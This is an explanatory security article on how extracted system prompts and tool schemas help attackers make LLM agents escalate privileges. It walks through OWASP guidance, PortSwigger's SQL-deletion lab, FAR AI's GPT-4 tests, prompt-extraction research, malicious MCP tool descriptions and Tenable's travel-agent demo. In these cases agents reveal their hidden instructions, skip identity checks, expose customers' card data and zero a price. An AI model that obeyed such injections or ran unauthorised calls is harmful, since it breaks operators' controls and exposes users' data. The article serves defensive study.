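# How leaked system prompts and tool lists lead to privilege escalation in LLM agents

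## How an agent gets its tools, and what a leaked prompt reveals

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a software system that also lets the model take actions, such as looking up an order, querying a database, sending an email or changing a file. Companies use agents for customer service, travel booking, programming and office work. The company that operates an agent writes standing instructions for it, called the system prompt, which the agent's software places in the model's input before the user's text. The software also adds a list of tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database query or an email sender, that the agent can run through its host program.

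Users normally cannot see the system prompt or the tool list, but a user can often get the model to reveal them, which security researchers call prompt extraction. The revealed text may mention functions that the operator never offered to that user. If the user asks the agent to run one and it complies, it uses its own permissions, which are often wider than the user's. The user can then get data or carry out an operation that they had no right to, which is called privilege escalation in computer security.

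It is less clear how much the leak is to blame, because the agent had those permissions before anyone saw the prompt, and a patient user might have found the function by guessing. The answer depends on what an agent does with its tools at each step.

### The tool-call loop

An ordinary program, the host, runs the agent's tools, because the model cannot run anything itself. The model has no connection to the company's database, and a sensible design keeps the database password out of its input. Suppose a customer of an online shop opens the support chat and asks where order 1182 is.

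1. The host program assembles the model's input: the system prompt, then the tool definitions, then the conversation so far, with the customer's question at the end. A tool definition consists of a name, a description in plain language and a list of parameters (the schema). The shop might have a tool named "order status" that takes one parameter, an order number.
2. The model writes its output. If it needs information, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and arguments: here "order status" with the argument 1182.
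3. The host program recognises the call and runs the function. The function logs in to the order database with credentials that the operator gave the agent, often a single account that serves every customer.
4. The host adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. The model either writes another call or answers the customer.

The developer can write the tool definitions into the host program, or the host can fetch them from elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that agents use to discover and call tools offered by separate servers. According to the essay *The Model Context Problem*, when an agent connects to an MCP server, it retrieves the names, descriptions and parameters of the available tools, and the model processes these the same way it processes the user's prompt.

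The model needs a tool's definition to write a correct call, so the definition of every tool the agent can use in a conversation must appear in the same input as the conversation. An operator who wants to hide a tool from the user must rely on the model not to mention it, or on a filter that catches any mention. The hidden context is everything in the input that the user does not see: the system prompt, the tool definitions and any policy text that the host looks up and inserts.

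Step 3 is the natural place for a permission check. The host has the logged-in customer's identity and can compare it with the owner of order 1182 before running the function. If the host skips this check, only the model's output in step 2 determines whether the customer can access other people's orders.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The model's output is a poor barrier because the model has no reliable way to tell the operator's instructions from anybody else's text. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) explains that the system prompt, the user's message, retrieved documents and tool results all arrive as one stream of tokens with no enforced boundary between them. Programmers largely fixed a similar weakness in databases with parameterised queries, which separate the command in a request from the values. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that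 nothing equivalent exists for a model's input, "so every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero".

A low success rate per attempt gives little protection when an attacker can retry. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of fifty succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types the instructions into the chat, and indirect if the agent reads them in a web page, email or file. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, defines the term more broadly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's definition is input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend,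 which includes accidents by honest users.

Tool definitions can reveal useful information when leaked, but they can also carry injections. *The Model Context Problem* recounts a finding by Invariant Labs, a security research company, that an attacker who supplies a tool can hide instructions in its description. For example, the description of a seemingly harmless calculator can include an instruction to read the user's private login key and pass it along as a parameter.

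What happens next is an example of an older problem called the confused deputy, in which someone gets a program to use its legitimate authority for them when they lack that authority themselves. In the shop, the deputy is the agent with its database login. The operator issued the account on purpose and nobody stole the password, so the login is valid. The query also looks like the thousands of others that the agent sends every day, but the agent is sending this one for someone who lacks the authority to make it.

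Kroll, a risk consultancy, describes a website that stores documents for many users and has an assistant that fetches them. The assistant's account can open everyone's documents, but its prompt instructs it to fetch only the current user's. A successful prompt injection bypasses that instruction, and the assistant returns another user's files. This is horizontal escalation because the files belong to a peer. Escalation is vertical if the data or operation belongs to a higher role. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* gives an example of a leak that could help an attacker escalate vertically. The system prompt includes the fact that the administrator role can modify user records, so an attacker who reads it learns which role to target.

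### What the agent may do and what the requester may do

Let A be the set of operations that the agent's credentials allow, and U the set of operations that the person making the request is entitled to perform. The agent's excess authority, A ∖ U, is the set of operations that the agent can perform but the requester may not.

An operation here means a function together with its arguments. Reading document 7 and reading document 8 are different operations, even though they go through the same tool. In Kroll's example, if D is the set of all documents and D_u the set that user u owns, then

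A = {read(d) : d in D}

U = {read(d) : d in D_u}

A ∖ U = {read(d) : d in D but not in D_u}

On a site with 10,000 documents, an assistant serving a user who owns 12 of them can perform 9,988 operations that the user isn't authorized to perform. The instruction in the prompt makes the model less likely to request these operations, but the assistant can still perform all of them.

U changes with the requester, but A stays the same if one account serves everybody. The same agent can therefore have no excess authority when serving an administrator and a great deal when serving an anonymous visitor.

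An attacker can obtain an operation x in A ∖ U through the agent only if the attacker knows enough to ask for x (with probability k), the model writes the call (m), and the host runs it (h). The chance of success is roughly k × m × h. Leaked tool descriptions raise k, perhaps from a small number to nearly 1, because the attacker no longer has to guess what the function is or what arguments it takes. Leaked operator rules can also raise m, since an attacker who knows the exact wording of a restriction can phrase a request to get around it. Neither leak changes A ∖ U. If the host checks each call against U and refuses anything outside it, h is zero and the attack fails regardless of what leaked.

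A leaked credential is different because it lets the attacker bypass both the model's reluctance and any checks in the host program. OWASP gives the scenario of a system prompt that contains the login for a tool. The attacker extracts the prompt and uses the login for other purposes. They also get all of A, the operations the credential permits, including those that no tool exposed. For example, a tool that could only look up delivery dates may have logged in with an account that can read every table. The operator has to revoke the credential, because it still works after the prompt is changed.

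*Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the training company SecureFlag, describes two kinds of leak. In one scenario, an attacker takes an API key (a password that one program uses to log in to another) from a system prompt or a tool definition. In another, the attacker extracts only the tool schemas. No credential leaks and no rule is visibly broken, but the attacker now has tool names and parameters to target.

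Another SecureFlag scenario falls between these. A support chatbot's prompt says to send users with a certain tier code to a premium agent and everyone else to a standard one. An attacker who reads the code uses it to claim to be a premium customer. The prompt includes the code only to describe the routing, but the code works as a password if the application accepts anyone who states it. It is a badly designed password because every premium customer shares it. Whether a leaked string counts as a credential therefore depends on how the rest of the system responds to it.

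OWASP's *MCP Top 10*, a different list that is still in beta, also has separate entries for the two problems. The exposure of tokens and secrets is first, and privilege escalation through "scope creep", in which permissions widen over time, is second.

### A shop assistant with a database tool

PortSwigger, which makes software for testing website security, runs a free training site called the Web Security Academy. One of its exercises, *Lab: Exploiting LLM APIs with excessive agency*, shows the whole sequence on a small scale. The target is an online shop with a live chat, where an assistant named "Arti Ficial" greets the visitor (siunam, 2024, *Exploiting LLM APIs with excessive agency*). The student must get the assistant to delete the account of a user named carlos.

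The official solution takes four messages. The student first asks the assistant which APIs it can access (an API is an interface through which one program calls another; here, the APIs are the assistant's tools). The answer includes a "Debug SQL API". SQL is the language programs use to work with databases, and the name suggests that a developer built the function for testing and left it in place. The student then asks what arguments the function takes and learns that its only argument is a string containing an entire SQL statement, so the caller can probably run any command on the database. Next, the student has the assistant fetch everything in the users table, which has username and password columns and an entry for carlos. Finally, the student has the assistant run a statement that deletes carlos's account from the table.

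In the notation above, A contains at least every SQL statement that this database account will execute, including reads and deletions in the users table. For a shop visitor, U contains actions such as browsing, buying and asking about products. Reading the user records and deleting carlos both lie in A ∖ U. The first exposes other customers' data, which is horizontal escalation, and the second is an administrator's job.

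The third step changes the kind of leak, because until then the student has only descriptions. The student now uses one description to make a call that the host should have refused, and the call exposes the users table, which holds passwords. If the shop stores the passwords in readable form, the student can log in as carlos through the normal login page and no longer needs the assistant.

The student needed to know that a database function existed, and found out simply by asking. The assistant revealed what tools it had without reciting its prompt. A visitor who skipped the first two questions and requested a database query might well have got the same result, though PortSwigger's solution does not try this. An instruction to keep the function's name secret would have slowed the student down. Removing the debugging function from the public-facing assistant would have stopped the attack,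 and so would using a database account that can only read the product table.

PortSwigger built this shop to be broken into, so the exercise is evidence that the mechanism works, but it doesn't measure how often real shops have the flaw. The assistant runs on a live model whose responses vary, and PortSwigger warns students that they may have to rephrase their requests. This is an example of m in the formula, since the model sometimes refuses a request and the student has to ask again.

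A companion exercise, PortSwigger's *Lab: Indirect prompt injection*, has the same goal, but here carlos himself often uses the chat to ask about a leather jacket. The student has to plant instructions where the assistant will read them when he does. This complicates the definition of U. Carlos is presumably entitled to close his own account, so a host that checks the call against the logged-in user would allow it. But the request really came from whoever wrote the planted text, and that person has no rights over carlos's account. With indirect injection, a permission check has to establish whose request it is, which cannot be determined from the login alone.

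### OWASP on the leak and the fault behind it

The 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, published in November 2024, was the first to give leaked system prompts their own entry. OWASP says operators should not treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. A prompt that describes roles and permissions, or contains passwords, may help an attacker who obtains it. But OWASP traces the fundamental risk to two earlier design decisions: leaving authorisation to the model and storing sensitive data where it should not be.

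In support, it argues that secrecy would fail even if attackers could not extract the prompt. Someone who uses the application for a while and watches how it responds to various requests will almost certainly work out many of its restrictions without seeing the prompt. If so, a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance only delays the attacker.

OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose prompt mentions a $5,000 daily transaction limit, and warns that an attacker who learns this could get around the limit. That would work only if nothing but the prompt enforces the limit. Customers generally know their daily limits, and they can't exceed them if the bank's payment system enforces them. A bank that relies on the prompt is using a model to apply a rule that a few lines of ordinary code would apply without exception.

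OWASP therefore advises that authorisation checks and privilege separation must happen outside the model, in a deterministic and auditable form. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, the operator should use several agents and give each one the least privilege it needs. OWASP also recommends keeping user roles and the permission structure out of the prompt, even though it says disclosure is not the real risk. These positions are consistent if the recommendation is about k. Giving attackers less to read makes their search longer, which helps as long as A ∖ U is not empty, and operators rarely know that it is empty.

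OWASP (2026) released the next edition on 3 August 2026. It renamed "System Prompt Leakage" to "Hidden Context Exposure" (LLM08:2026), and the entry now covers the extraction, inference or reconstruction of any operational text that the user is not supposed to see. *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article SC Media produced in partnership with the OWASP project, lists system prompts, developer instructions, tool schemas and policy information as hidden context. The addition of tool schemas matters most for privilege escalation, because a schema gives an internal function's name and the arguments it accepts, while a system prompt may not mention the function. The student in the PortSwigger exercise had to learn only the name and arguments.

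The 2026 edition treats exposure as something that makes other risks worse, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Leaked rules make prompt injection more precise, and leaked tool schemas give an attacker more ways to exploit an agent that has too much power. Severity therefore ranges from informational, when the hidden text contains nothing useful, to critical, when disclosure leads to a large data theft or lets the attacker run their own code. Invicti quotes the edition's advice that practitioners assume "that hidden context is discoverable". SC Media reports that hidden context should not be the *sole* control for authorisation, which is a little milder than the 2025 wording and allows prompt instructions as an extra layer on top of real checks.

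OWASP covers the excess power in another entry, Excessive Agency, which rose from sixth place to third, and traces it to three causes. Excessive functionality means the agent has tools that the job does not require, such as the shop's debugging function. Excessive permissions means the account behind a tool can do too much. Respan mentions an integration meant only for reading whose login can also update and delete. Excessive autonomy means a high-impact action goes ahead without anyone confirming it. The first two enlarge A, and the third removes a check before the call runs.

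Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that limiting an AI system's agency also limits its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. This objection may be right for a maintenance agent that works on its own, where it is hard to say who the requester is and so what U should contain. It is much weaker for a shop assistant, because limiting what the assistant does for a visitor to what that visitor may do denies them nothing they were entitled to.

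### Recorded incidents and demonstrations

For the 2026 edition, OWASP also compared its members' votes with recorded incidents for the first time. The project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to read the records, and that 6,639 records (86%) had enough detail to sort. The vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Hidden Context Exposure ranked eighth, one place lower than its predecessor.

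We can learn little about leaked prompts from these totals. Neither Invicti nor ReversingLabs gives a number of incidents for Hidden Context Exposure, and the category's rank can't substitute for one because it rests mostly on votes. Some of the 7,714 incidents are probably discoveries rather than attacks, since a vulnerability database generally records reported flaws whether or not an attacker ever used them. And if someone read a tool list and then misused a tool, the case could reasonably be counted under Excessive Agency, and the count would not show that a leak came first.

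Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten by incident count alone, but the experts' vote kept it first. OWASP attributes the low count to teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. Invicti concludes from the low count that the defences are working. The count cannot show that, because it would also be low if attacks were rare, or if they were common but companies did not report them.

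Recorded incidents don't yet show how often a leaked tool list leads to escalation in practice. Most of the detailed evidence comes from demonstrations, in which a researcher attacks an agent, sometimes one built for the purpose, and publishes the steps. A demonstration can show that an attack works on a given system and which permission it abused. The firms that run these demonstrations often sell protection against the same attacks, which gives them a reason to choose systems that will fail.

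## Getting the prompt and tool list out of an agent, and trying to keep them secret

One of the first demonstrations came from FAR AI, a nonprofit research group, in late 2023, soon after OpenAI let developers build GPT-4 assistants that could call functions. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) made an assistant for an invented food-delivery service, with functions for fetching the menu, ordering a dish and checking refund eligibility. When they asked for the definitions of all its functions, the assistant gave them in full. It then called any function they named with any input they supplied, even input of a type the schema ruled out. They also got it to propose an SQL injection, which hides a database command in an ordinary input, and to try it on one of its own functions.

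GPT-4 sometimes refused calls that looked harmful, such as moving money to a new account, but the researchers easily persuaded it to make them. In another test, they hid an instruction in an uploaded document. When asked to summarise the document, an assistant called a money-transfer function instead.

This case study covered one model in an application the researchers wrote themselves, and they reported no success rates. The leaked schema mattered less than the unchecked inputs, since customers were meant to use the ordering functions anyway. Pelrine and colleagues accept that a schema is not usually sensitive by itself. They advise developers to treat any function the model can call as cautiously as a public API.

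### Asking the agent

Models have since become better at refusing direct requests for their instructions, but they may still disclose them when asked to put them in another format. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) wrote 80 system prompts containing secrets and kept the 46 that their test models would not disclose when asked directly. They then asked for the same text in other formats, counting even a fragment or a paraphrase as a leak. GPT-4.1-mini leaked something from 44 of the 46 prompts when asked for YAML, a format used for configuration files, but from only four when asked for Base64, which encodes data as a string of letters and digits. The researchers think the model treats the request as a harmless conversion of text it already has.

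Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, automated the asking. Their attacker is itself a programming agent, and it chooses among 28 kinds of request that the researchers devised beforehand. Half are single messages, such as asking the model to reflect on its own instructions, and half are conversations that build up over several turns. The agent gives each kind of request s a score:

score(s) = r + √2 × √(ln N / n)

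Here r is the share of attempts with s that have succeeded, n is the number of those attempts, and N is the number of attempts of all kinds. The square root is large when the agent has hardly tried s. After 20 attempts, a request that worked in six of ten tries scores about 1.37, while one that failed in its only try scores about 2.45. The agent therefore retries the request that failed before settling on the one that has worked more often.

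In January 2026 they ran this attacker against 41 commercial models, with up to 20 attempts each, and reported success on all of them. A single request was enough for 33 models, and the other eight needed a longer conversation. Closed models took 4.8 turns on average, compared with 2.4 for models with published weights. GPT-5.2-codex was among the most resistant, and the attack on it succeeded after 11 turns.

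The researchers also tried Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which passes some work to subordinate agents. When simply asked, it disclosed its own instructions, which were nearly 7,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The subordinate agents refused at first, so the researchers told Claude Code to use extraction techniques on them, and it obtained their prompts too.

### Longer prompts and hidden output

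Most extraction experiments use a chatbot with a short prompt that shows the attacker everything it writes. A working agent usually has a long prompt full of tool definitions, and the user may see only its actions. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of both differences in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*. They gave a GPT-4o chatbot 150 prompts at five levels of complexity, from a persona of about 100 tokens to real commercial prompts of 4,000 or more. A simple existing attack recovered less as the prompts became longer and more structured, and also when a script removed the model's reasoning and tool calls from the final answer.

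Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, likewise concluded that short prompts leak more easily than long ones. But in their tests GPT-4.1 leaked 63% to 80% of the long prompts, depending on the attack, and only 29% to 41% of the prompts in one of the short sets. Longer prompts are probably harder to extract in general, but an operator can't rely on length to keep a prompt secret.

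Li and colleagues then built a stronger attack. It starts with a template of the parts a structured prompt usually contains (a role, capabilities, steps and an answer format) and recovers them one at a time. After each answer, a second model compares the recovered text with the template and writes the next question to ask for what is missing. On the chatbot, this attack recovered 31% of the original prompts' key terms (including domain concepts, operations and restrictions), compared with 20% for the best older method.

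They also attacked six agents that operate phones, web browsers and desktop computers. They put their questions on a web page as visible text, and the agents read them from the screen and typed their answers. The new attack recovered 77% of the key terms from one phone agent but only 4% from SeeAct, a web agent with very wordy tool descriptions. Most of the older methods recovered nothing from most of the agents.

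Two of the older methods ask the service ordinary questions that don't mention the prompt, such as asking it to introduce itself, and then have a model guess what instructions would produce the answers. On the chatbot, they recovered less than 5% of the key terms. OWASP argues that a patient user can work out an application's restrictions by watching it, and this may still be right, because a restriction shows up in what the agent refuses to do. But the exact name of an internal function and its parameters may not appear anywhere in the agent's behavior, so inference is a poor way to get the tool list.

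### Leaks through tools, interfaces and public collections

The agent can also pass its context to an outsider during an ordinary tool call. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes a tool and waits for people to install it. The tool's code receives only the arguments that the model writes, so it cannot see the conversation itself. The attacker therefore designs the tool's name and description so that the agent picks it and fills in its parameters with the user's request, the conversation so far or the list of other installed tools. The description presents this information as something the tool needs to work correctly, without giving any suspicious order.

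Jia and colleagues trained a small model to write such descriptions. They rewarded the model when a test agent chose the tool, and rewarded it further according to how much of the context the agent included in the tool's arguments. They trained on 800 simulated users and tested on others. When the attack targeted the tool list, an agent running on GPT-5.1 chose the malicious tool for 85% of the simulated users, and in those cases passed it 84% of the names of the user's other tools. The stronger models tended to be more vulnerable, perhaps because they follow tool descriptions more faithfully.

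The attack succeeded less often against a commercial agent. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, picked the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases when choosing from 20 tools that the researchers presented through MCP. The victim in these tests is the user who installed the tool, and the attack did not target the system prompt. But an outsider who learns which other tools an agent has can choose which ones to attack.

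Some interfaces list tools by design. Anyone allowed to connect their own program to an MCP server can read its tool list directly, even if the model would never reveal it.

Users can also extract the prompts of an agent that runs on their own computer. In *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, a section of his software weblog, Simon Willison describes intercepting the system prompt of Claude Code, which is closed source. Zheng and colleagues note that others have recovered the prompts of Claude Code's subagents by unpacking the program's files.

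An attacker may not need to extract anything, because other people publish what they find. Li and colleagues took some of their commercial prompts from three public collections of leaked prompts on GitHub. These prompts may be out of date, since operators can change their prompts at any time.

### Checking an extraction

Someone who extracts a prompt usually has no original to compare it with, so Zheng and colleagues checked whether a model's answers agreed with each other. They repeated the same request and also tried different ones, then measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. They averaged the two results and counted 0.7 or more as a success. The reasoning is that a model that makes up its instructions should make up something different each time.

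They tested this method where the true prompt was available. xAI had published the prompt of its Grok model, and the extracted version scored 0.89 for similarity to it. The extracted prompt for one of Claude Code's subagents scored 0.94 against the text from the unpacked program. For two programming agents with public source code, the scores were 0.87 (Google's Gemini CLI) and 0.67 (OpenAI's Codex CLI). In tests with known prompts, agreement between answers had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy.

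The claim of success on all 41 models is still much weaker than it sounds. Only Grok reproduced actual prompt text. The researchers graded 68% of the extractions as weak, meaning they contained a basic identity and general principles about being helpful and avoiding harm, which a modern chatbot could write from its training alone. Zheng and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and a model reached this way may have no system prompt unless the caller supplies one. There would then be nothing to extract, but the answers could still agree.

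Eleven of the 41 models also named the wrong company as their developer, most often OpenAI. Six of the eleven never gave the right name, however the researchers phrased the question. The likely cause is training on text written by other companies' models. A model can evidently repeat the same false answer, so checking whether its answers agree won't catch the error.

A model can invent tools for much the same reason. It writes text that is likely to follow the request, and nothing forces it to check that text against its input. If someone asks for a list of internal functions, the model is likely to give a plausible one whether or not the functions exist, and leaked prompts on the public web give it plenty of examples to imitate. In the ContextLeak tests on Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, about a quarter of the tool names that reached the attacker were not on the user's list. Some of those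 may be errors in the text matching that Jia and colleagues used, but the share was only 4% for GPT-5.1.

Li and colleagues give an example of a reconstructed prompt that mixes true and invented content. The original prompt describes a warehouse bot with functions for checking stock, reordering it and predicting demand. Their attack recovered all three, but it also added duties that the original never mentions, including supplier reliability and regulatory compliance. The reconstruction still scored 100% on key terms, because that measure counts what the attacker found and does not penalize additions.

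Similarity scores can also mislead in the opposite direction. In the same example, an older attack got back an empty stock report that named none of the three functions, yet the report scored 83 out of 100 for similarity in meaning. The reconstruction that included all three scored 85. The difference between the two results matters a lot for privilege escalation, because the attacker needs the function names and parameters and has little use for the bot's tone of voice.

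Willison uses an informal version of the agreement test. When OpenAI released a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, he asked for its prompt in several ways, got the same text each time and concluded that he probably had the real one. But answers can agree and still be wrong if every request leads the model to the same web page. That same month, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of Grok, refused to show its prompt, and someone else then posted what looked like an extract from it. Willison noted that the model might have searched the web and found the published prompt of ordinary Grok.

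A tool is easier to verify than an instruction because the attacker can try to use it. The model can also invent the result of a call, so the attacker has to check for an effect outside the conversation, such as a new order in the customer's account. In the PortSwigger exercise, the student knows the database function is real because it deleted carlos's account.

### Instructions, filters and rewritten prompts

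An operator can try to keep the prompt secret by telling the model not to reveal it, blocking answers that contain it, or rewording it so that the model is less likely to leak it. The studies tested all three defenses but measured success differently, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Defence | Test | Measure of leakage | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to reveal | Das and colleagues, GPT-4 | Near-copies of the prompt | 46–99% | 0% |
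| Instruction not to reveal | Das and colleagues, Gemma-2 | Near-copies of the prompt | 68–89% | 65–75% |
| Instruction not to reveal | Zheng and colleagues, average of four models | Similarity to the prompt | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Instruction describing known attacks | Zheng and colleagues, average of four models | Similarity to the prompt | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Instruction not to reveal | Li and colleagues, GPT-4o, separate defence test | Key terms recovered | 50% | 15% |
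| Output filter | Das and colleagues, five models | Near-copies of the prompt | 29–99% | 0–32% |
| Rewritten prompt | Sahu and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini, YAML | Any leak | 44 of 46 | 29 of 46 |
| Rewritten prompt | Sahu and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-flash, YAML | Any leak | 28 of 46 | 2 of 46 |
| Rewritten prompt | Sahu and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B, YAML | Any leak | 41 of 46 | 25 of 46 |

An instruction not to reveal the prompt appeared to work perfectly on GPT-4 in the tests by Das and colleagues, but was nearly useless in those by Zheng and colleagues. This is partly because the two studies counted leaks differently. Das and colleagues counted a leak only if the answer scored at least 0.9 for similarity to the original, so a loose summary that named every tool could count as a successful defence. They also used only three attacks and did not adapt them to the defence. Their table gives identical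 results for all three attacks wherever the instruction was in place, which is odd and may mean that they tested the instruction only once for each set of prompts.

Zheng and colleagues measured how close the answers were to the original prompt. A model that refuses to quote its prompt can still describe it. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked slightly more with the plain instruction than without it (0.62 against 0.60). Describing the known attacks to the model helped more, but all four models still scored above 0.5.

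The result from Li and colleagues is more encouraging for operators. Under the instruction, their attack lost about 70% of the key terms it had recovered before, while general similarity to the prompt fell only from 81 to 73. The attacker still learned what kind of assistant it was, but missed most of the specifics that escalation depends on. The researchers had not designed the attack to get around a defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better. The two methods that guess the prompt from ordinary answers did no worse under the instruction, presumably because they don't rely on requests the model would refuse.

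An output filter runs outside the model, so an attacker can't disable it with a prompt. The filter that Das and colleagues tested withholds an answer if it contains the whole prompt or a long enough run of words from it. This stopped most near-copies, and the 32% that remained came from Llama-3 with a set of very short prompts. But the filter compares text literally, so it misses a translation, a paraphrase or a Base64 version of the prompt, none of which shares a long run of words with the original. A filter on the agent's replies also can't stop a malicious tool of the kind that Jia and colleagues built, because the context leaks through a tool call.

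Operators can try to catch such tools before anyone installs them, but the detectors that Jia and colleagues tested, including a scanner made specifically for MCP tools, missed 97% to 100% of the team's tools. The detectors look for suspicious commands, and the tools' descriptions contained none.

For the rewriting defence, Sahu and colleagues had a reasoning model replace a loose statement that something was confidential with explicit rules. The new prompts told the target model to refuse any request that would expose the secret and to put this rule above all others. The rewrite nearly ended the YAML leaks on Gemini-2.5-flash, but more than half of the prompts still leaked on the other two models in the table. When the researchers asked LLaMA-3-8B for text with letters swapped for similar-looking digits, the rewrite slightly increased leaks, from 28 prompts to 30. An operator would have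 to test the rewritten prompt on the model it is for, and again after changing models.

In Sahu and colleagues' example, the rewritten prompt still contains the secret key. Removing the key would have protected it on every model and in every format.

### What secrecy is worth

The case for secrecy is that a leaked prompt helps the attacker with the next step. Li and colleagues tried to measure this with a prompt injection meant to make the chatbot print a set phrase. It succeeded in 13% of cases, and in 77% when they added the prompt that their attack had extracted.

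That comparison overstates the effect of the leak, because the wording of the injection changed too. One of the older extraction methods had recovered almost none of the original's key terms, yet adding its output still raised the success rate to 41%. So a good part of the gain seems to come from the new wording, or from adding any text that resembles a system prompt. Printing a phrase is also very different from getting an agent to run a function that the user has no right to run. The experiment supports the idea that a leak raises m, the chance that the model writes the call, but it doesn't measure the size of that increase in a real escalation.

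Secrecy also slows attackers down. Eight of the 41 models in the *Just Ask* tests did not reveal their prompts after a single request, and a casual user who gets a refusal may give up. Repeated attempts also give the operator more chance to notice. These benefits are real, and adding an instruction not to reveal the prompt takes almost no effort.

An agent usually runs on the same prompt for every user, so one successful extraction can expose it to everyone. Even if only one attacker in a hundred can extract the prompt, somebody probably will once several hundred have tried, and that person can post it in a public collection. The prompt then stays exposed until the operator rewrites it, and renaming the tools and changing their parameters is more work than rewording a paragraph. The operator may not know that the prompt has leaked.

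Some developers don't try to keep their prompts secret. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude chat service, going back to July 2024. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Mistral's Vibe, both programming agents, are open source, including their prompts. In a post that Willison reproduces, Igor Babuschkin of xAI explained that the company left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what instructions it gives Grok. But when Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed prompt lines that, as Willison points out, were missing from the versions it had published.

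These examples show that a widely used product can survive with its prompt public, but not that every operator could safely publish theirs. A programming agent on someone's own computer mostly works with that person's files and permissions, so knowing its tool list lets them do little they couldn't already do. A company's service agent may hold a login to every customer's records, and that login gives its operator good reason to be nervous about publishing the tool list.

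## A travel-booking agent that showed other customers' cards and changed a price to zero

The security company Tenable, in *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), described an attack on a customer-service agent that could open every customer's record. Tenable's researchers had built the agent for an imaginary travel business using Microsoft Copilot Studio, which lets employees who can't program build agents and connect them to company data. They also made up the customers, so nobody lost real money or card numbers.

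### The agent and its instructions

The agent kept its reservations in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing a company's files and lists. Tenable gave it three tools for working with them, which Copilot Studio calls actions:

- Create item adds a reservation when a customer books a trip.
- Get item fetches a reservation by its number, so that the agent can send the customer a summary.
- Update item changes an existing reservation, for example its dates or the number of guests.

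The agent could also look up the prices and availability of extras such as a spa day. It did all of this without human approval. The customer records contained names, contact details and credit card details.

Tenable's written instructions required the agent to verify a customer's identity before sharing information or changing a booking, according to the press release reprinted in KBI.Media's *Tenable Research Finds No-Code Agentic AI Can Be Used for Financial Fraud*. SecurityBrief US describes the same rule. The rule restricts who can use the agent but not what a verified customer can change.

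Tenable also tried to limit the agent through its choice of tools. The researchers gave it SharePoint's "get item" action but left out "get items", which returns many records at once. They expected this to let each user see only one reservation at a time.

### From the tool list to the cards and the price

The researchers first asked the agent which tools it had, and it refused to tell them. They then reworded the request to look like part of the agent's own instructions and asked for a complete list of actions with names and descriptions. The agent gave them the list in response to this reworded request, which was a variant of a known prompt injection.

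Next they asked for the details of reservations 23 to 25. The agent, which had refused a plain request for its tool list, returned all three, including the customers' credit card details. Tenable writes in its blog post that this took "no tricks, no hacks", only a straightforward request, but according to the press release, the researchers "coerced" the agent into skipping the identity check.

Finally, the researchers told the agent to change the price of a trip. The agent called update item and changed the price field, which held the nightly rate, from $1,000 to $0. Tenable calls the researchers' message a prompt injection too.

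Reading other customers' card details was horizontal escalation. The agent fetched the reservation for any number it received, and nothing outside the model checked whether it belonged to the person asking. Changing the price was vertical escalation, because setting prices is a job for the company's staff. Customers may edit their own bookings, but the tool that let them change the dates also let them change the price.

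The identity rule could have prevented the agent from showing other customers' cards if the model had followed it every time. It would not have prevented the price change, because a customer who proves who they are and then asks for a free trip has passed the only check in the instructions.

### Why a tool for one record returned three

Get item worked as intended. Microsoft's reference page for these actions, *SharePoint*, describes it as an action that "gets a single item by its id". Tenable had limited the number of records per call but had set no limit on the number of calls, and a model can write as many calls as a request seems to need. When the researchers asked for three reservations, the agent ran get item three times and put the results in one message.

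The number of records matters less than Tenable's surprise suggests, because a single call for reservation 24 would also have exposed a stranger's card. If the agent had allowed only one reservation per conversation, an attacker could have started a new conversation for each one.

Reservation numbers are also easy to guess. Microsoft defines the item's Id as an integer, so a customer who knows their own number can try the ones on either side. The connection to SharePoint accepts up to 600 calls a minute, so someone could in principle try 10,000 reservations in about 17 minutes. The agent would be slower because the model has to write every call, but an attacker could leave a script running overnight. Long random reservation numbers would make guessing much harder, but they would not protect a customer whose number appeared in a forwarded email.

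Get items could have been the safer choice because it accepts a filter that restricts which records it returns. If the host program set that filter to the logged-in customer's account, the tool would return only that customer's bookings. Get item takes only a site, a list, an Id and an optional setting for columns, none of which identifies the person asking. But if the model wrote the filter for get items, that tool would be worse than get item, because an attacker could ask for everyone's bookings in a single call.

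### Checking the record and the field

Object-level authorisation checks whether a person may perform an operation on a particular record, and field-level authorisation checks which parts of that record they may read or change. Tenable's agent had neither check outside the model.

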